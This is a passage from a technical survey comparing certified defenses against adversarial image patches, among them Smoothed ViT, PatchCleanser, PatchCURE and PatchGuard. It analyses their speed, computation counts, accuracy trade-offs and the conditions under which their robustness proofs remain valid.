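Li and colleagues also drop tokens to detect patches. For a patch of up to 17 pixels, they remove each 2 × 2 group of tokens in turn, which takes 0.92 seconds per image. Removing full-height bands instead takes 0.11 seconds, because there are 13 band positions rather than 169 group positions, but it lowers certified accuracy for detection from 77.7% to 74.5%.

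### How fast is Smoothed ViT?

The published speeds for Smoothed ViT appear to conflict. Salman and colleagues describe their defense as "close in speed to a standard (non-robust) ResNet", but elsewhere in the same paper as two to five times slower. Xiang and colleagues measured it at between 0.8 and 20.5 images per second, compared with 295.5 for an undefended ResNet-50.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of model and stride. The factor of two applies to ViT-S and the factor of five to ViT-B, both with a stride of 10 and both compared with a ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues tested ViT-B. Their faster result has an operation count of 63.3 billion, which matches 23 views with 19-pixel columns, and their slower one has 920.8 billion, which matches 224 views with 37-pixel columns. The remaining difference comes from how each group measured speed:

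| | Salman and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | A100 (data centre) | RTX A4000 (workstation) |
| Images per batch | 1,024 | 4 |
| Data loading | excluded | included |
| Undefended ViT-B, images per second | 1,078 | 191.7 |
| 19-pixel columns, stride 10 | 325 (3.3 times slower) | 20.5 (9.4 times slower) |
| 37-pixel columns, stride 1 | 17.4 (62 times slower) | 0.8 (240 times slower) |

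The undefended model was also 5.6 times as fast in the first set of measurements as in the second, so differences in hardware and in the treatment of data loading explain much of the gap. But they do not explain why the slowdown relative to the undefended model is about three to four times as large in the second set.

Batching probably explains most of that for the faster setting. When Xiang and colleagues processed one image at a time, each of the 23 views took about 7.7 milliseconds, almost the same as the 7.5 milliseconds for a full pass of the undefended model. A single view's 28 tokens are too few to keep a graphics card busy, so the run time depends mainly on the time needed to start each operation. A large batch contains enough tokens that reducing the arithmetic also shortens the run time.

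A system that handles one image at a time can still batch several views of that image. Views with 28 tokens can go into one batch and views with 42 into another, which avoids padding.

The figure of 0.8 images per second needs a different explanation, because Xiang and colleagues found the same throughput with batches of 4, 8 and 32. It is about the speed expected from 224 full passes per image, although the reported operation count clearly reflects dropped tokens. Their table lists ECViT with the same operation count as this setting and nearly the same time for a single image, but a throughput of 2.25 images per second. Most likely, the throughput test for Smoothed ViT processed the hidden tokens as well. Based on the operation count, dropping them and using large batches could give a speed of up to about 3.7 images per second on that card.

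The same comparison also understates how fast ViP can be. Its operation counts equal those of 224 and 23 full passes, so the reimplementation by Xiang and colleagues did not drop any tokens, although the original method by Li and colleagues does.

The times reported by Salman and colleagues also have a weakness, because they seem to be the measured time for one column position multiplied by the number of views. Their extended results give exactly one tenth of the original time for a stride of 10, and the same time for 19-pixel and 25-pixel columns on ViT-B, although the wider columns more often touch a third token column. This introduces an error of some tens of percent at most, far less than the gap between the two papers.

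The claim of near-ResNet speed therefore holds only for a small transformer with a stride of 10 and large batches. With ViT-B at the same stride, the defense is likely to run three to ten times slower than the undefended model, depending on how well the system batches the views.

### Double masking saves much less

A 64-pixel mask fully hides at most 4 × 4 = 16 of the 196 tokens, or 8.2%. PatchCleanser's default masks often hide fewer because most do not line up with the token grid. For example, a mask that starts at pixel 33 covers pixels 33 to 96 and fully hides only three tokens along that axis. On average, the 36 default masks fully hide 11.1 tokens, or 5.7%.

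A stride of 32 aligns every mask with the grid. The masks start at pixels 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 160, so there are still six per axis, and each hides exactly 16 tokens. By the covering rule for mask sets, they cover any patch up to 64 − 32 + 1 = 33 pixels wide, one pixel more than the default set.

The same approach works for other numbers of masks. Planning for a 33-pixel patch gives 192 patch positions per axis, and 192 divides into strides that are multiples of 16:

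| Masks per axis | Stride | Mask side | Tokens hidden by one mask | First round (full passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 128 | 64 (32.7%) | 2.7 instead of 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 96 | 36 (18.4%) | 7.3 instead of 9 |
| 4 | 48 | 80 | 25 (12.8%) | 13.9 instead of 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 16 (8.2%) | 33.0 instead of 36 |
| 12 | 16 | 48 | 9 (4.6%) | 137 instead of 144 |

Dropping tokens helps most with large masks, which already need the fewest passes. The saving roughly doubles in the second round and in certification, where two masks are on the image. Over all 666 pairs of the aligned 36-mask set, the masks hide an average of 30 tokens, or 15%. CertMask would gain even less than double masking, because Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks, which hide at most nine tokens. Each of CertMask's 1,176 passes would take almost as much computation as before.

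The four-mask set is the closest to Smoothed ViT in running time. In the PatchCleanser experiments, it took about as long as 4.7 undefended passes per clean image, which token dropping would reduce to roughly three. Smoothed ViT with a stride of 10 takes 3.6. The four masks had 82.7% clean and 44.3% certified accuracy, well above Smoothed ViT's 68.3% and 36.9%, although PatchCleanser's model had more pretraining data. The four-mask accuracies were measured with blanked pixels, so a designer would have to measure them again with dropped tokens.

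### Keeping the guarantee

Dropping tokens does not weaken the proofs. If a mask hides the whole patch, the remaining tokens are identical for the clean and patched images, so the network gives both the same label. The same holds for a column view that the patch does not touch. But the proofs assume a correct implementation, and several kinds of bugs can invalidate the guarantee.

The program has to keep tokens that are only partly hidden, because dropping them also removes visible pixels and makes the image harder to recognise. It must still blank the hidden pixels in those tokens. Otherwise, a patch just outside a 19-pixel column can change a token that the view includes. A 32-pixel patch could then affect up to 66 of the 224 views instead of 50, and a lead of 101 votes would no longer be enough to certify the prediction. In double masking, masks that line up with the token grid avoid this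 problem, because every token is then either fully hidden or fully visible.

Certification must also treat hidden tokens the same way inference does. If a researcher certifies an image using blank tokens but the deployed system drops them, the two versions may disagree on some masked copies of that image, even if their average accuracy is nearly the same. Two-mask correctness for one version therefore does not prove two-mask correctness for the other.

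With two masks, the program should use their combined area to decide which tokens to drop. If it drops the tokens under the first mask but only blanks those under the second, swapping the masks changes the network's input. The label could then depend on the order of the masks, and checking the 666 unordered pairs would no longer be enough. Two masks together may also completely hide a token that each hides only in part, so certification and inference need the same rule for such tokens.

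Batching views with different numbers of tokens can cause a similar error. If the program pads the shorter views, it has to exclude the padding from attention. Otherwise a view's label may depend on which other views are in its batch.

### Dropping tokens by their content

In all these methods, the mask's position alone determines which tokens to drop. Other methods choose tokens by their content, either to save computation or to remove a suspected patch. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens with unusual statistics and applies random transformations to them. It transforms enough tokens to cover at least half of the patch.

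They tested the method on ImageNet and Caltech-101 against four known attacks and reported accuracy under attack within two to three percentage points of the clean baseline. These results don't certify robustness, because part of the patch may remain in the image, and an attacker who knows the selection rule can design a patch whose tokens look ordinary.

Content-based pruning can also be part of a certified defense if the network chooses which tokens to keep separately for each masked view. When a mask hides the patch, the remaining pixels are the same as in the clean image, so the network keeps the same tokens and gives the same label as it would for the clean image under that mask. The proof fails if the system chooses the tokens once from the unmasked image and reuses that choice for every view, because the patch could then affect which tokens remain even in the views that hide it.

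An attacker may be able to slow such a system down even when its proof is valid. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) covers attacks that make a network keep more tokens than usual. It also finds that countermeasures, including confidence-based caps and adversarial training, reduce the attacker's influence but do not remove it. In a mask-based defense, a patch using such an attack could increase the computation for every view in which it remains visible. Dropping tokens by mask position avoids this risk, because the attacker cannot change the number of tokens in a view.

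## Computing the early layers once: PatchCURE

With double masking on pixels, every masked copy goes through all 12 layers of a ViT-B, although most of the image is the same in each copy. PatchCURE instead masks the features inside the network, so the layers before the masking run once per image and only the later layers run again for each mask.

This is safe only if the patch affects a small, known block of features at the point where the masks are applied. Xiang and colleagues ensure this by restricting how far information can travel across the image in the early layers. Their defense classifies an image as follows:

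1. Run the first ℓ layers, in their restricted form, once on the whole image and store the resulting features.
2. Apply each mask to the stored features and run the remaining layers on each masked copy.
3. Choose the label by double masking, adding any second masks to the same stored features.

The split layer ℓ ranges from 0 to 12 for a ViT-B and from 0 to 50 for a ResNet-50. A larger ℓ reduces repeated computation but restricts the information available to more of the network.

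### Why ordinary features cannot be masked

Moving the masks to a later layer of an ordinary vision transformer gives no robustness, because a single attention layer spreads the effect of a patch to every token.

Convolutional networks spread information more slowly, but a standard one still has a very large receptive field by its last layer. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives ResNet-50's as 483 × 483 pixels, which is more than twice as wide as the image.

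They also measured how much damage this allows by applying ResNet-50's final classification layer separately to each position of its last feature map, which gives one local prediction per position. On 5,000 ImageNet images, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%. On the easier ImageNette, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. The network's overall prediction was wrong for more than 99% of the attacked images on both datasets.

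The overall prediction failed more often than the local predictions because the network takes a plain average of the local ones, and the patch produces a few extremely large values that dominate that average. A defense therefore has to limit how many features a patch can reach, and has to combine those features more safely.

A feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, so a patch near the edge has little influence on it. The proof still has to count that feature as corrupted, because the attacker can choose any pixel values.

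### How many features a patch can spoil

The number of spoiled features can be worked out along one axis at a time. Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field, and s the distance between the receptive fields of neighbouring features. Number the features from 0, so that feature i depends on pixels i × s to i × s + r − 1. A patch that starts at pixel j covers pixels j to j + p − 1. The two overlap if

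j − r + 1 ≤ i × s ≤ j + p − 1.

This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ of them are multiples of s. The patch can therefore spoil at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

neighbouring features along the axis. Padding at the image border shifts the receptive fields but does not change this count. The formula is the same as the one for column voting, where the visible column takes the place of the receptive field.

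If the features are the pixels themselves, r and s are both 1 and the formula gives p, as it should. For the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, r is 483 and s is 32, so the formula gives 17. That layer has only seven features along each axis, so the patch may spoil all of them.

PatchCURE's main setting divides the 14 × 14 grid of tokens into seven vertical strips, each 14 tokens high and two wide. In the first ℓ layers, tokens exchange information only within their strip. Each strip is 32 pixels wide, so r and s are both 32, and a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most ⌈63/32⌉ = 2 strips.

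The masks are built the same way as for pixels, but with strips as the unit. Each mask has to hide two neighbouring strips out of seven, and moving it one strip at a time gives 7 − 2 + 1 = 6 positions. This spacing is the default, and the test command in the artifact appendix by Xiang and colleagues also uses it.

They also tested narrower strips and small square blocks. The table shows how the layout of the groups determines the number of masks. Its last column gives the computation at ℓ = 9 when all the first-round labels agree, in passes of the undefended model:

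| Group of tokens | Groups in the image | Groups a 32-pixel patch can spoil | Masks | Hidden by one mask | Most that two masks hide | Passes at ℓ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 strip | 7 | 2 | 6 | 28.6% | 57.1% | 2.25 |
| 14 × 1 strip | 14 | 3 | 12 | 21.4% | 42.9% | 3.75 |
| 2 × 2 block | 49 | 4 | 36 | 8.2% | 16.3% | 9.75 |

Strips need few masks because the masks move in only one direction. But each mask hides the full height of the image, including parts far above or below the patch. Blocks keep much more of the image visible but need as many masks as PatchCleanser's default set.

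A designer can also use fewer masks by moving the mask further each time. With 14 × 1 strips, moving it two strips at a time requires a mask four strips wide, and six such masks cover all positions. These hide the same tokens as the six masks for 14 × 2 strips. The 14 × 2 strips should work better, since their features contain information from twice as much of the image and the masks are no larger.

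### Larger patches

The bound also shows how patches larger than planned affect each layout. The six masks for 14 × 2 strips cover patches up to 33 pixels wide, because (33 + 32 − 1)/32 is exactly 2. A 34-pixel patch can corrupt three strips, so the masks must be three strips wide, and two of them together can hide six of the seven strips.

Once a square patch is 66 pixels wide, covering less than 9% of the image, it can corrupt four strips. Two masks can then hide every feature, and certification fails for almost every image. With 14 × 1 strips this happens at 82 pixels, and with 2 × 2 blocks not until 162 pixels.

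In experiments with larger patches, Xiang and colleagues likewise found that the defense with 14 × 2 strips was the most sensitive to patch size and that 2 × 2 blocks were more robust. PatchCleanser was the most robust because its masks act directly on the pixels.

### How the certificate carries over

Write g for the restricted early layers and h for the rest of the network. The label for an image x depends only on its features g(x), so one can treat the features as if they were the image. The certificate requires the correct label under every pair of feature masks:

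h(g(x) ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for all masks m and m′ in the set.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch to x and produces x′. By the bound, g(x′) and g(x) differ only inside a block of features that some mask m* hides completely. Therefore

g(x′) ⊙ m* = g(x) ⊙ m*,

and the two sides remain equal when a second mask is added. The proof of double masking uses nothing about the pixels beyond this equality, so it applies to the features without any change.

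The certificate is valid but somewhat conservative, so some images that fail the test may still be robust. It covers every possible value of the spoiled features, although a real patch can produce only values that the early layers can compute from pixels. It also assumes that the patch spoils two strips, although a patch that lines up with a strip spoils only one.

PatchCURE also has the limits of double masking, including the assumed maximum patch size and the need for a clean image with a known label.

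Certification takes much less computation. Six masks form 21 unordered pairs, and all of them can use the same stored features. At ℓ = 9, checking an image means running 9 layers once and the other 3 layers 21 times, which equals (9 + 63)/12 = 6 forward passes, compared with 666 for PatchCleanser with 36 masks.

In the artifact appendix, Xiang and colleagues estimate three days of computing for one of the commands that reproduce their main results, and 24 hours for all the others together. The slow command probably runs the setting with 36 masks at ℓ = 0. Their basic test takes a few seconds on 100 images. It shows 53% certified accuracy for a setting that reaches 44.2% on the full validation set, so the sample is useful for checking an installation but too small for comparing settings.

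### What could break the proof

The proof requires that the early layers pass no information between groups. A vision transformer's normalisation step meets this requirement because it works on each token separately. A layer that rescales features using an average over the whole feature map would violate it, since the patch could change the average and thereby every feature.

The same problem can arise when the network runs at lower numerical precision. If the program picks the rounding scale from the largest value in the feature map, a patch that produces a very large value changes the rounding everywhere. A scale fixed in advance avoids this.

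In an ordinary transformer, the class token gathers information from the whole image. If all the strips shared one class token, it would spread the patch's effect from the corrupted strips to the others. Each strip therefore needs its own copy of the token in the early layers, and a mask must hide the copies for the strips it covers.

### Building the restricted layers

Xiang and colleagues call their restricted transformer ViT-SRF, for "small receptive field". It differs from an ordinary ViT only in its attention step, where each token attends only to tokens in its own group. The groups are the same in every layer, so adding layers doesn't enlarge the receptive field. If the groups changed between layers, information could pass between them and the receptive field would grow.

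Local attention cuts the number of different token pairs to compare from 19,110 in the full grid of 196 tokens to 2,646 within seven strips of 28 tokens. This hardly reduces the total work, because attention between tokens accounts for only about 4% of a layer's computation at this image size.

Small groups can increase the computation because each group has its own class token. The ordinary model has 197 tokens, of which 196 are image tokens and one is a class token. Using seven strips raises the total to 203, fourteen strips to 210, and 49 blocks to 245. The operation counts that Xiang and colleagues report rise accordingly. Rearranging the tokens into groups also takes some time.

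For convolutional networks, PatchCURE uses BagNet, an existing variant of ResNet-50 designed to make predictions easier to interpret. BagNet replaces some filters with ones that cover a single position, which keeps the receptive field at 17, 33 or 45 pixels depending on the version. It also moves some filters in smaller steps, so the feature maps are larger and require more computation.

The following table shows the networks without any masks or defense, with all their layers restricted where applicable:

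| Network | Clean accuracy | Operations per image (billions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.7% | 17.6 | 191.7 |
| ViT with 14 × 2 strips | 79.4% | 17.6 | 195.2 |
| ViT with 14 × 1 strips | 77.4% | 18.1 | 190.4 |
| ViT with 2 × 2 blocks | 72.7% | 21.1 | 166.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 4.1 | 295.5 |
| BagNet-45 | 74.7% | 16.1 | 184.5 |
| BagNet-33 | 73.0% | 16.4 | 192.2 |
| BagNet-17 | 67.3% | 15.8 | 192.0 |

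Restricting the transformer to 14 × 2 strips lowers accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and barely changes its speed. BagNet takes about four times as many operations as ResNet-50 and runs about one and a half times slower. The accuracy figures are for models with every layer restricted. A smaller ℓ reduces the loss in accuracy because the later layers can still combine information from the whole image.

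### Training with masked features

Without the masking procedure, the network is an ordinary classifier, so Xiang and colleagues could train it with standard methods. For the transformers, they started from a publicly available masked autoencoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They trained the ResNet and BagNet models from scratch on the same images.

During training, PatchCURE places random masks on the features at the split layer to prepare the later layers for masked features at inference. Cutout serves the same purpose in PatchCleanser, and neither affects the proof.

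Unlike PatchCleanser, which works with any existing classifier, PatchCURE requires a network trained for the chosen grouping. The designer must also choose the split layer before training, since it determines which layers are restricted and where the training masks go. Trying five split layers means fine-tuning five networks, whereas PatchCleanser can switch to a different mask set without retraining.

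Xiang and colleagues do not compare PatchCURE with and without masked training, or test a search like Greedy Cutout for the most damaging masks. Such a search would take less computation here than with pixel masks, because it could compute the early layers once per training image and repeat only the later ones for each mask, and there are only six masks to try.

### Counting the computation

Let q be the average number of times the later layers run per image. If all 12 layers take the same amount of computation, the total in undefended passes is

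(ℓ + q(12 − ℓ))/12.

For ℓ = 9 and q = 6, the formula gives (9 + 18)/12 = 2.25 passes. The reported count is 48.8 billion operations, or 48.8/17.6 = 2.77 passes. Solving for q with 2.77 passes gives 8.1, so the later layers ran about two more times per image than the first round requires. The extra runs come from images whose predictions differ across the six masks.

The same calculation works for the other split layers. The table also shows how long a single image takes relative to the undefended ViT-B, which needs 7.5 milliseconds:

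| Split layer ℓ | Passes if q = 6 | Passes from reported operations | Implied q | Time relative to undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.4 |
| 11 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 2.19 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 2.77 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 3.50 | 4.34 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 5.78 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.23 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

From ℓ = 3 to ℓ = 11, q stays between 7.4 and 8.2, so the model with q = 8 gives a good estimate of the computation for a split layer that Xiang and colleagues did not test. At ℓ = 8, for example, it gives (8 + 32)/12 = 3.3 passes. Testing a disagreeing mask takes six runs of the later layers, so these values of q also imply that the defense tests an average of 0.23 to 0.36 disagreeing masks per clean image.

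For ℓ between 3 and 10, the time for a single image also agrees closely with the operation count. At ℓ = 11 and 12 it is longer than predicted, because the total is small and the overhead of rearranging tokens makes up more of it. The undefended transformer with 14 × 2 strips already takes 9.2 milliseconds for a single image, although it needs no more operations than ViT-B.

Moving the split one layer later saves (q − 1)/12 passes, or about 0.6 passes when q is 8. With 2 × 2 blocks, q is about 68 on clean images, so each layer saves about 5.6 passes. But a block-based defense at ℓ = 9 would still take about 18 passes, assuming predictions on its masked images disagree as often as they do at ℓ = 0. Using strips therefore contributes as much to PatchCURE's speed as sharing layers does.

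An attacker can still slow the defense down by making the masked predictions disagree. With six masks, the later layers run at most 36 times, or 21 if the system stores its results. At ℓ = 9, this is equivalent to 9.75 passes, or 6 with stored results. Challenger masking needs at most 11 runs, which would lower the maximum to 3.5 passes. PatchCleanser's worst case is 1,296 passes, or 666 with stored results.

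### The operation count at ℓ = 0

The last row of the table does not fit the model. Every image needs at least six runs, but the reported 92.0 billion operations equal only 5.2 full passes, so each run must have taken fewer operations than a full pass.

Dropping the masked tokens would explain this. A mask over two strips hides 56 of the 196 tokens, which leaves 140 plus the class token. A run on these 141 tokens takes about 12.3 billion operations, according to the formula for a transformer layer's operation count. The reported total then corresponds to 7.4 runs, or about 8.0 if the program also drops the tokens under the second mask in the second round. Both figures are consistent with those for the other split layers.

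The other groupings support the same explanation. With 14 × 1 strips at ℓ = 0, the count of 217.5 billion equals 12.4 full passes. If no tokens were dropped, at most 3% of clean images could have entered the second round, far fewer than with 14 × 2 strips. If tokens were dropped, the same count corresponds to 16 runs. With 2 × 2 blocks, the count of 1,084 billion corresponds to 68 runs on the remaining tokens, the same number as PatchCleanser takes with its 36 masks.

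The run times show no such saving. A single image takes 7.2 times as long as on the undefended model with 14 × 2 strips, and 15.6 times as long with 14 × 1 strips. These ratios are close to the 7.4 and 16 expected if every run processed the full set of tokens. Throughput is also lower at ℓ = 0 than at ℓ = 3 (19.7 against 23.9 images per second), even though ℓ = 0 has the lower reported operation count.

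Xiang and colleagues do not state whether they drop masked tokens. The program that counted the operations probably dropped them, while the timed version either kept them or lost the time it saved to the work of selecting tokens. The operation counts at ℓ = 0 are therefore a poor guide to the speed of the published defense, but they show that a faster implementation may be possible.

At the other split layers, the steady value of q suggests that the program kept the masked tokens. Dropping them after the split would reduce the computation in each run of the later layers by about 29% in the first round. At ℓ = 9 with 8.1 runs, the total would fall from 2.77 to about 2.2 passes. The designer would then have to measure clean and certified accuracy again.

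### Splitting before the first layer

At ℓ = 0 no layer is restricted and the masks are applied to the input, so PatchCURE is a form of PatchCleanser. The grouping determines only the shape of the masks, which are full-height bands 64 pixels wide for strips and 64-pixel squares for 2 × 2 blocks.

The squares start every 32 pixels and line up with the token grid, like the aligned mask set described for token dropping. The defense certifies 61.6% of ImageNet images with these masks, compared with 61.1% with PatchCleanser's default masks, which mostly do not line up. Aligning the masks therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy on this model.

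Bands are a poor choice at ℓ = 0 unless speed matters, because they hide more of the image than squares do and there are no shared layers to benefit from them. With six bands, certified accuracy is 47.8%. Xiang and colleagues include this setting to show the effect of changing only the split layer.

### Splitting after the last layer

At ℓ = 12, every transformer layer is restricted. The part that runs for each mask only averages the visible features and applies one linear layer to produce the class scores. With 768 values per feature and 1,000 classes, that layer takes 768,000 multiplications, about 1/23,000 of a ViT-B pass. Running this part 36 times, the worst case, adds less than 0.2% to the computation, so an attacker cannot noticeably slow the defense down by making the masked predictions disagree.

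This makes defending against two patches practical. At ℓ = 12, the 666 first-round combinations of 36 masks add about 3% of an undefended pass. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 2 × 2 blocks against two 32 × 32 patches and reported 72.0% clean accuracy, 34.9% certified accuracy and 164.6 images per second. Against one patch, the same grouping runs at 158.1 images per second, so the extra combinations had no visible effect on speed.

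The agreement detector can also replace double masking as the procedure that combines the masked predictions. With this detector, 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 12 certify detection for 64.7% of images at 196.8 images per second. With PatchCleanser's pixel masks, the detector certifies 74.3% but processes only 2.5 images per second. The predictions under all six feature masks are correct for the certified 64.7%, so they can disagree on at most 35.3% of clean images.

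In their slides, Xiang and colleagues describe many earlier defenses in the same way, as a restricted network followed by a rule for combining its outputs. Smoothed ViT and ECViT restrict the network to narrow image columns and take a majority vote. PatchGuard uses a BagNet and combines its outputs with robust masking, which makes it the defense most similar to PatchCURE at ℓ = 12.

### PatchGuard on the same networks

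Robust masking relies on small receptive fields, which limit a patch to corrupting a few of the network's features. To change the prediction, the attacker has to give those features very large values. PatchGuard detects unusually large values in the feature map and removes them before adding up the rest. Xiang and colleagues describe the attacker as having to choose between large values, which the defense removes, and smaller ones, which have too little effect.

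In practice, an attacker may be able to change the result with feature values just too small for the defense to remove, and an image on which this is possible cannot be certified. The defense may also remove features from a clean image by mistake. Double masking tries every position where spoiled features could be, so it does not have to recognise them.

PatchGuard's published figures on ImageNet are 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. PatchCURE with 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 12 reaches 78.3% and 44.2%. That comparison mixes several changes, because PatchCURE also uses a stronger network and newer training methods. Xiang and colleagues therefore tested both defenses on the same networks:

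| Network | PatchGuard, clean | PatchCURE, clean | PatchGuard, certified | PatchCURE, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with 14 × 2 strips | 76.9% | 78.3% | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| ViT with 14 × 1 strips | 75.2% | 76.3% | 29.9% | 47.1% |
| ViT with 2 × 2 blocks | 69.6% | 71.3% | 33.0% | 46.8% |
| BagNet-45 | 67.9% | 72.4% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 67.2% | 70.8% | 24.0% | 42.2% |
| BagNet-17 | 60.4% | 65.4% | 27.6% | 44.1% |

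(The paper gives PatchCURE's certified accuracy for BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 in three places and swaps the two values in one of them. The table uses the version that appears twice.)

On every network, double masking certifies at least 13 percentage points more images than robust masking, and its clean accuracy is one to five points higher. With 14 × 2 strips, both methods use the same network, so the 21-point gain in certified accuracy comes from the rule for combining features.

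The transformer mainly improves clean accuracy. Moving PatchGuard from BagNet-17 to the transformer with 14 × 2 strips raises its clean accuracy from 60.4% to 76.9%, but lowers its certified accuracy from 27.6% to 23.1%. With double masking, the same change raises clean accuracy from 65.4% to 78.3% and barely changes certified accuracy.

PatchGuard's certified accuracy drops quickly as receptive fields grow, because each patch then corrupts a larger share of the features. Double masking loses less, at least for the transformers. Going from 2 × 2 blocks to 14 × 2 strips lowers certified accuracy by ten points with robust masking but by less than three with double masking, and raises clean accuracy by seven points with either. Double masking therefore lets a designer use larger receptive fields to make the network more accurate while keeping most of its certified accuracy.

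Double masking, the better rule, barely slows the transformers. With 14 × 2 strips, they process 189.9 images per second with double masking and 193.4 with robust masking. The difference is larger for BagNet-17, which processes 115.1 with double masking and 181.2 with robust masking. BagNet's feature map is much finer, so there are probably many more mask positions to try, and even a single linear layer takes noticeable time when it runs hundreds of times.

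## Measuring the trade-off and choosing a setting

PatchCURE and PatchCleanser together offer more than a dozen settings, each with its own clean accuracy, certified accuracy and speed. No setting is best on all three measures, so a designer has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

### The 2024 comparison

The PatchCURE paper (Xiang et al., 2024) has the fullest comparison, using ImageNet, one 32 × 32 patch and one RTX A4000. Throughput is for clean images in batches of four, and latency is the time for a single image. The comparison also includes BagCert and Clipped BagNet, two earlier defenses that run a BagNet once and combine its features by voting or by clipping large values. In the table, rows with a split layer ℓ are PatchCURE settings, on ViT-B unless stated otherwise.

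| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Latency (ms) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| 14 × 1 strips, ℓ = 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 | 9.8 | 18.1 |
| 2 × 2 blocks, ℓ = 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 | 9.7 | 21.1 |
| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 | 13.8 | 27.4 |
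| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 | 16.5 | 38.6 |
| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 21.1 | 48.8 |
| ViT-L, 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 24 | 80.3% | 47.7% | 58.0 | – | – |
| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 32.4 | 76.3 |
| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 | 44.1 | 101.8 |
| 14 × 2 strips, ℓ = 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | 54.3 | 92.0 |
| PatchCleanser, fast | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 | 82.7 | 216 |
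| 14 × 1 strips, ℓ = 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 | 117.2 | 217.5 |
| PatchCleanser, robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | 460.6 | 1,205 |
| 2 × 2 blocks, ℓ = 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 433.3 | 1,084 |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 | 1,593.9 | 920.8 |
| ViP, robust | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 | 1,637.2 | 3,938.4 |
| ViP, fast | 75.3% | 38.3% | 7.7 | 174.2 | 404.4 |
| Smoothed ViT, robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 | 1,577.1 | 920.8 |
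| Smoothed ViT, fast | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 | 177.3 | 63.3 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 | 11.6 | 17.5 |
| Column smoothing, ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 | 2,476.8 | 920.9 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 | 11.6 | 17.5 |

### What extra time buys

With 14 × 2 strips, moving the split from layer 12 to layer 0 raises certified accuracy by 3.6 points and makes the defense nearly ten times slower. Switching to 2 × 2 blocks at layer 0 adds another 13.8 points and slows the defense by another factor of ten.

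Moving the split from ℓ = 12 to ℓ = 3 increases the time per image (one second divided by the throughput) from 5.3 to 41.8 milliseconds, or about 4 milliseconds per layer. The accuracy gained per layer shrinks quickly. Going from ℓ = 12 to ℓ = 11 adds 1.7 points of certified accuracy, almost half of the total gain, and 0.8 points of clean accuracy. The last three layers together add 0.1 points of clean accuracy and no certified accuracy.

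Among the slower settings, the fast version of PatchCleanser gains the most certified accuracy for the time it adds. It takes 29 milliseconds more per image than 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 0 and certifies 7.3 points more, or about 4 milliseconds per point. The robust version takes another 396 milliseconds and certifies another 6 points, or 66 milliseconds per point.

### Settings that another setting beats

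A designer can rule out any setting that another beats on clean accuracy, certified accuracy and throughput. PatchCURE with 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 12 beats every earlier defense in the table on all three measures, except PatchCleanser and ECViT. ECViT has slightly higher clean accuracy, but PatchCURE with the same strips at ℓ = 11 beats it on all three.

Among PatchCURE's settings, 14 × 1 strips beat 2 × 2 blocks on all three measures at ℓ = 12. There is also little reason to use 14 × 2 strips at ℓ = 0, because they are slower than at ℓ = 3 and gain only 0.1 points of clean accuracy. The fast PatchCleanser setting certifies more images than 14 × 1 strips at ℓ = 0 and is 50% faster, though its clean accuracy is half a point lower.

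Fast PatchCleanser certifies the most images of any setting in the table that runs at 12.5 images per second or faster. Xiang and colleagues' slides therefore describe PatchCURE correctly as the best defense at every level of efficiency only if PatchCleanser counts as a PatchCURE setting with ℓ = 0, as they intend.

### Why the shape of the masks matters so much

Certified accuracy depends on how much of the image a pair of masks can hide. The shape of the token groups determines that amount, and moving the split does not change it. The effect of shape on certified accuracy is clearest at ℓ = 0, where all the layers are unrestricted and clean accuracy is nearly the same for every shape.

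Zhou and colleagues add a useful result that is missing from the original comparison. They used PatchCURE as the baseline for MRCert, with 14 × 1 strips split at ℓ = 6, and trained the network with the published PatchCURE scripts. The next table includes their figures:

| Groups | Most that two masks hide | Certified, ℓ = 12 | Certified, ℓ = 6 | Certified, ℓ = 0 | Certified share of correctly labelled images, ℓ = 12 | The same share, ℓ = 0 |
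|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 2 strips | 57.1% | 44.2% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 56% | 58% |
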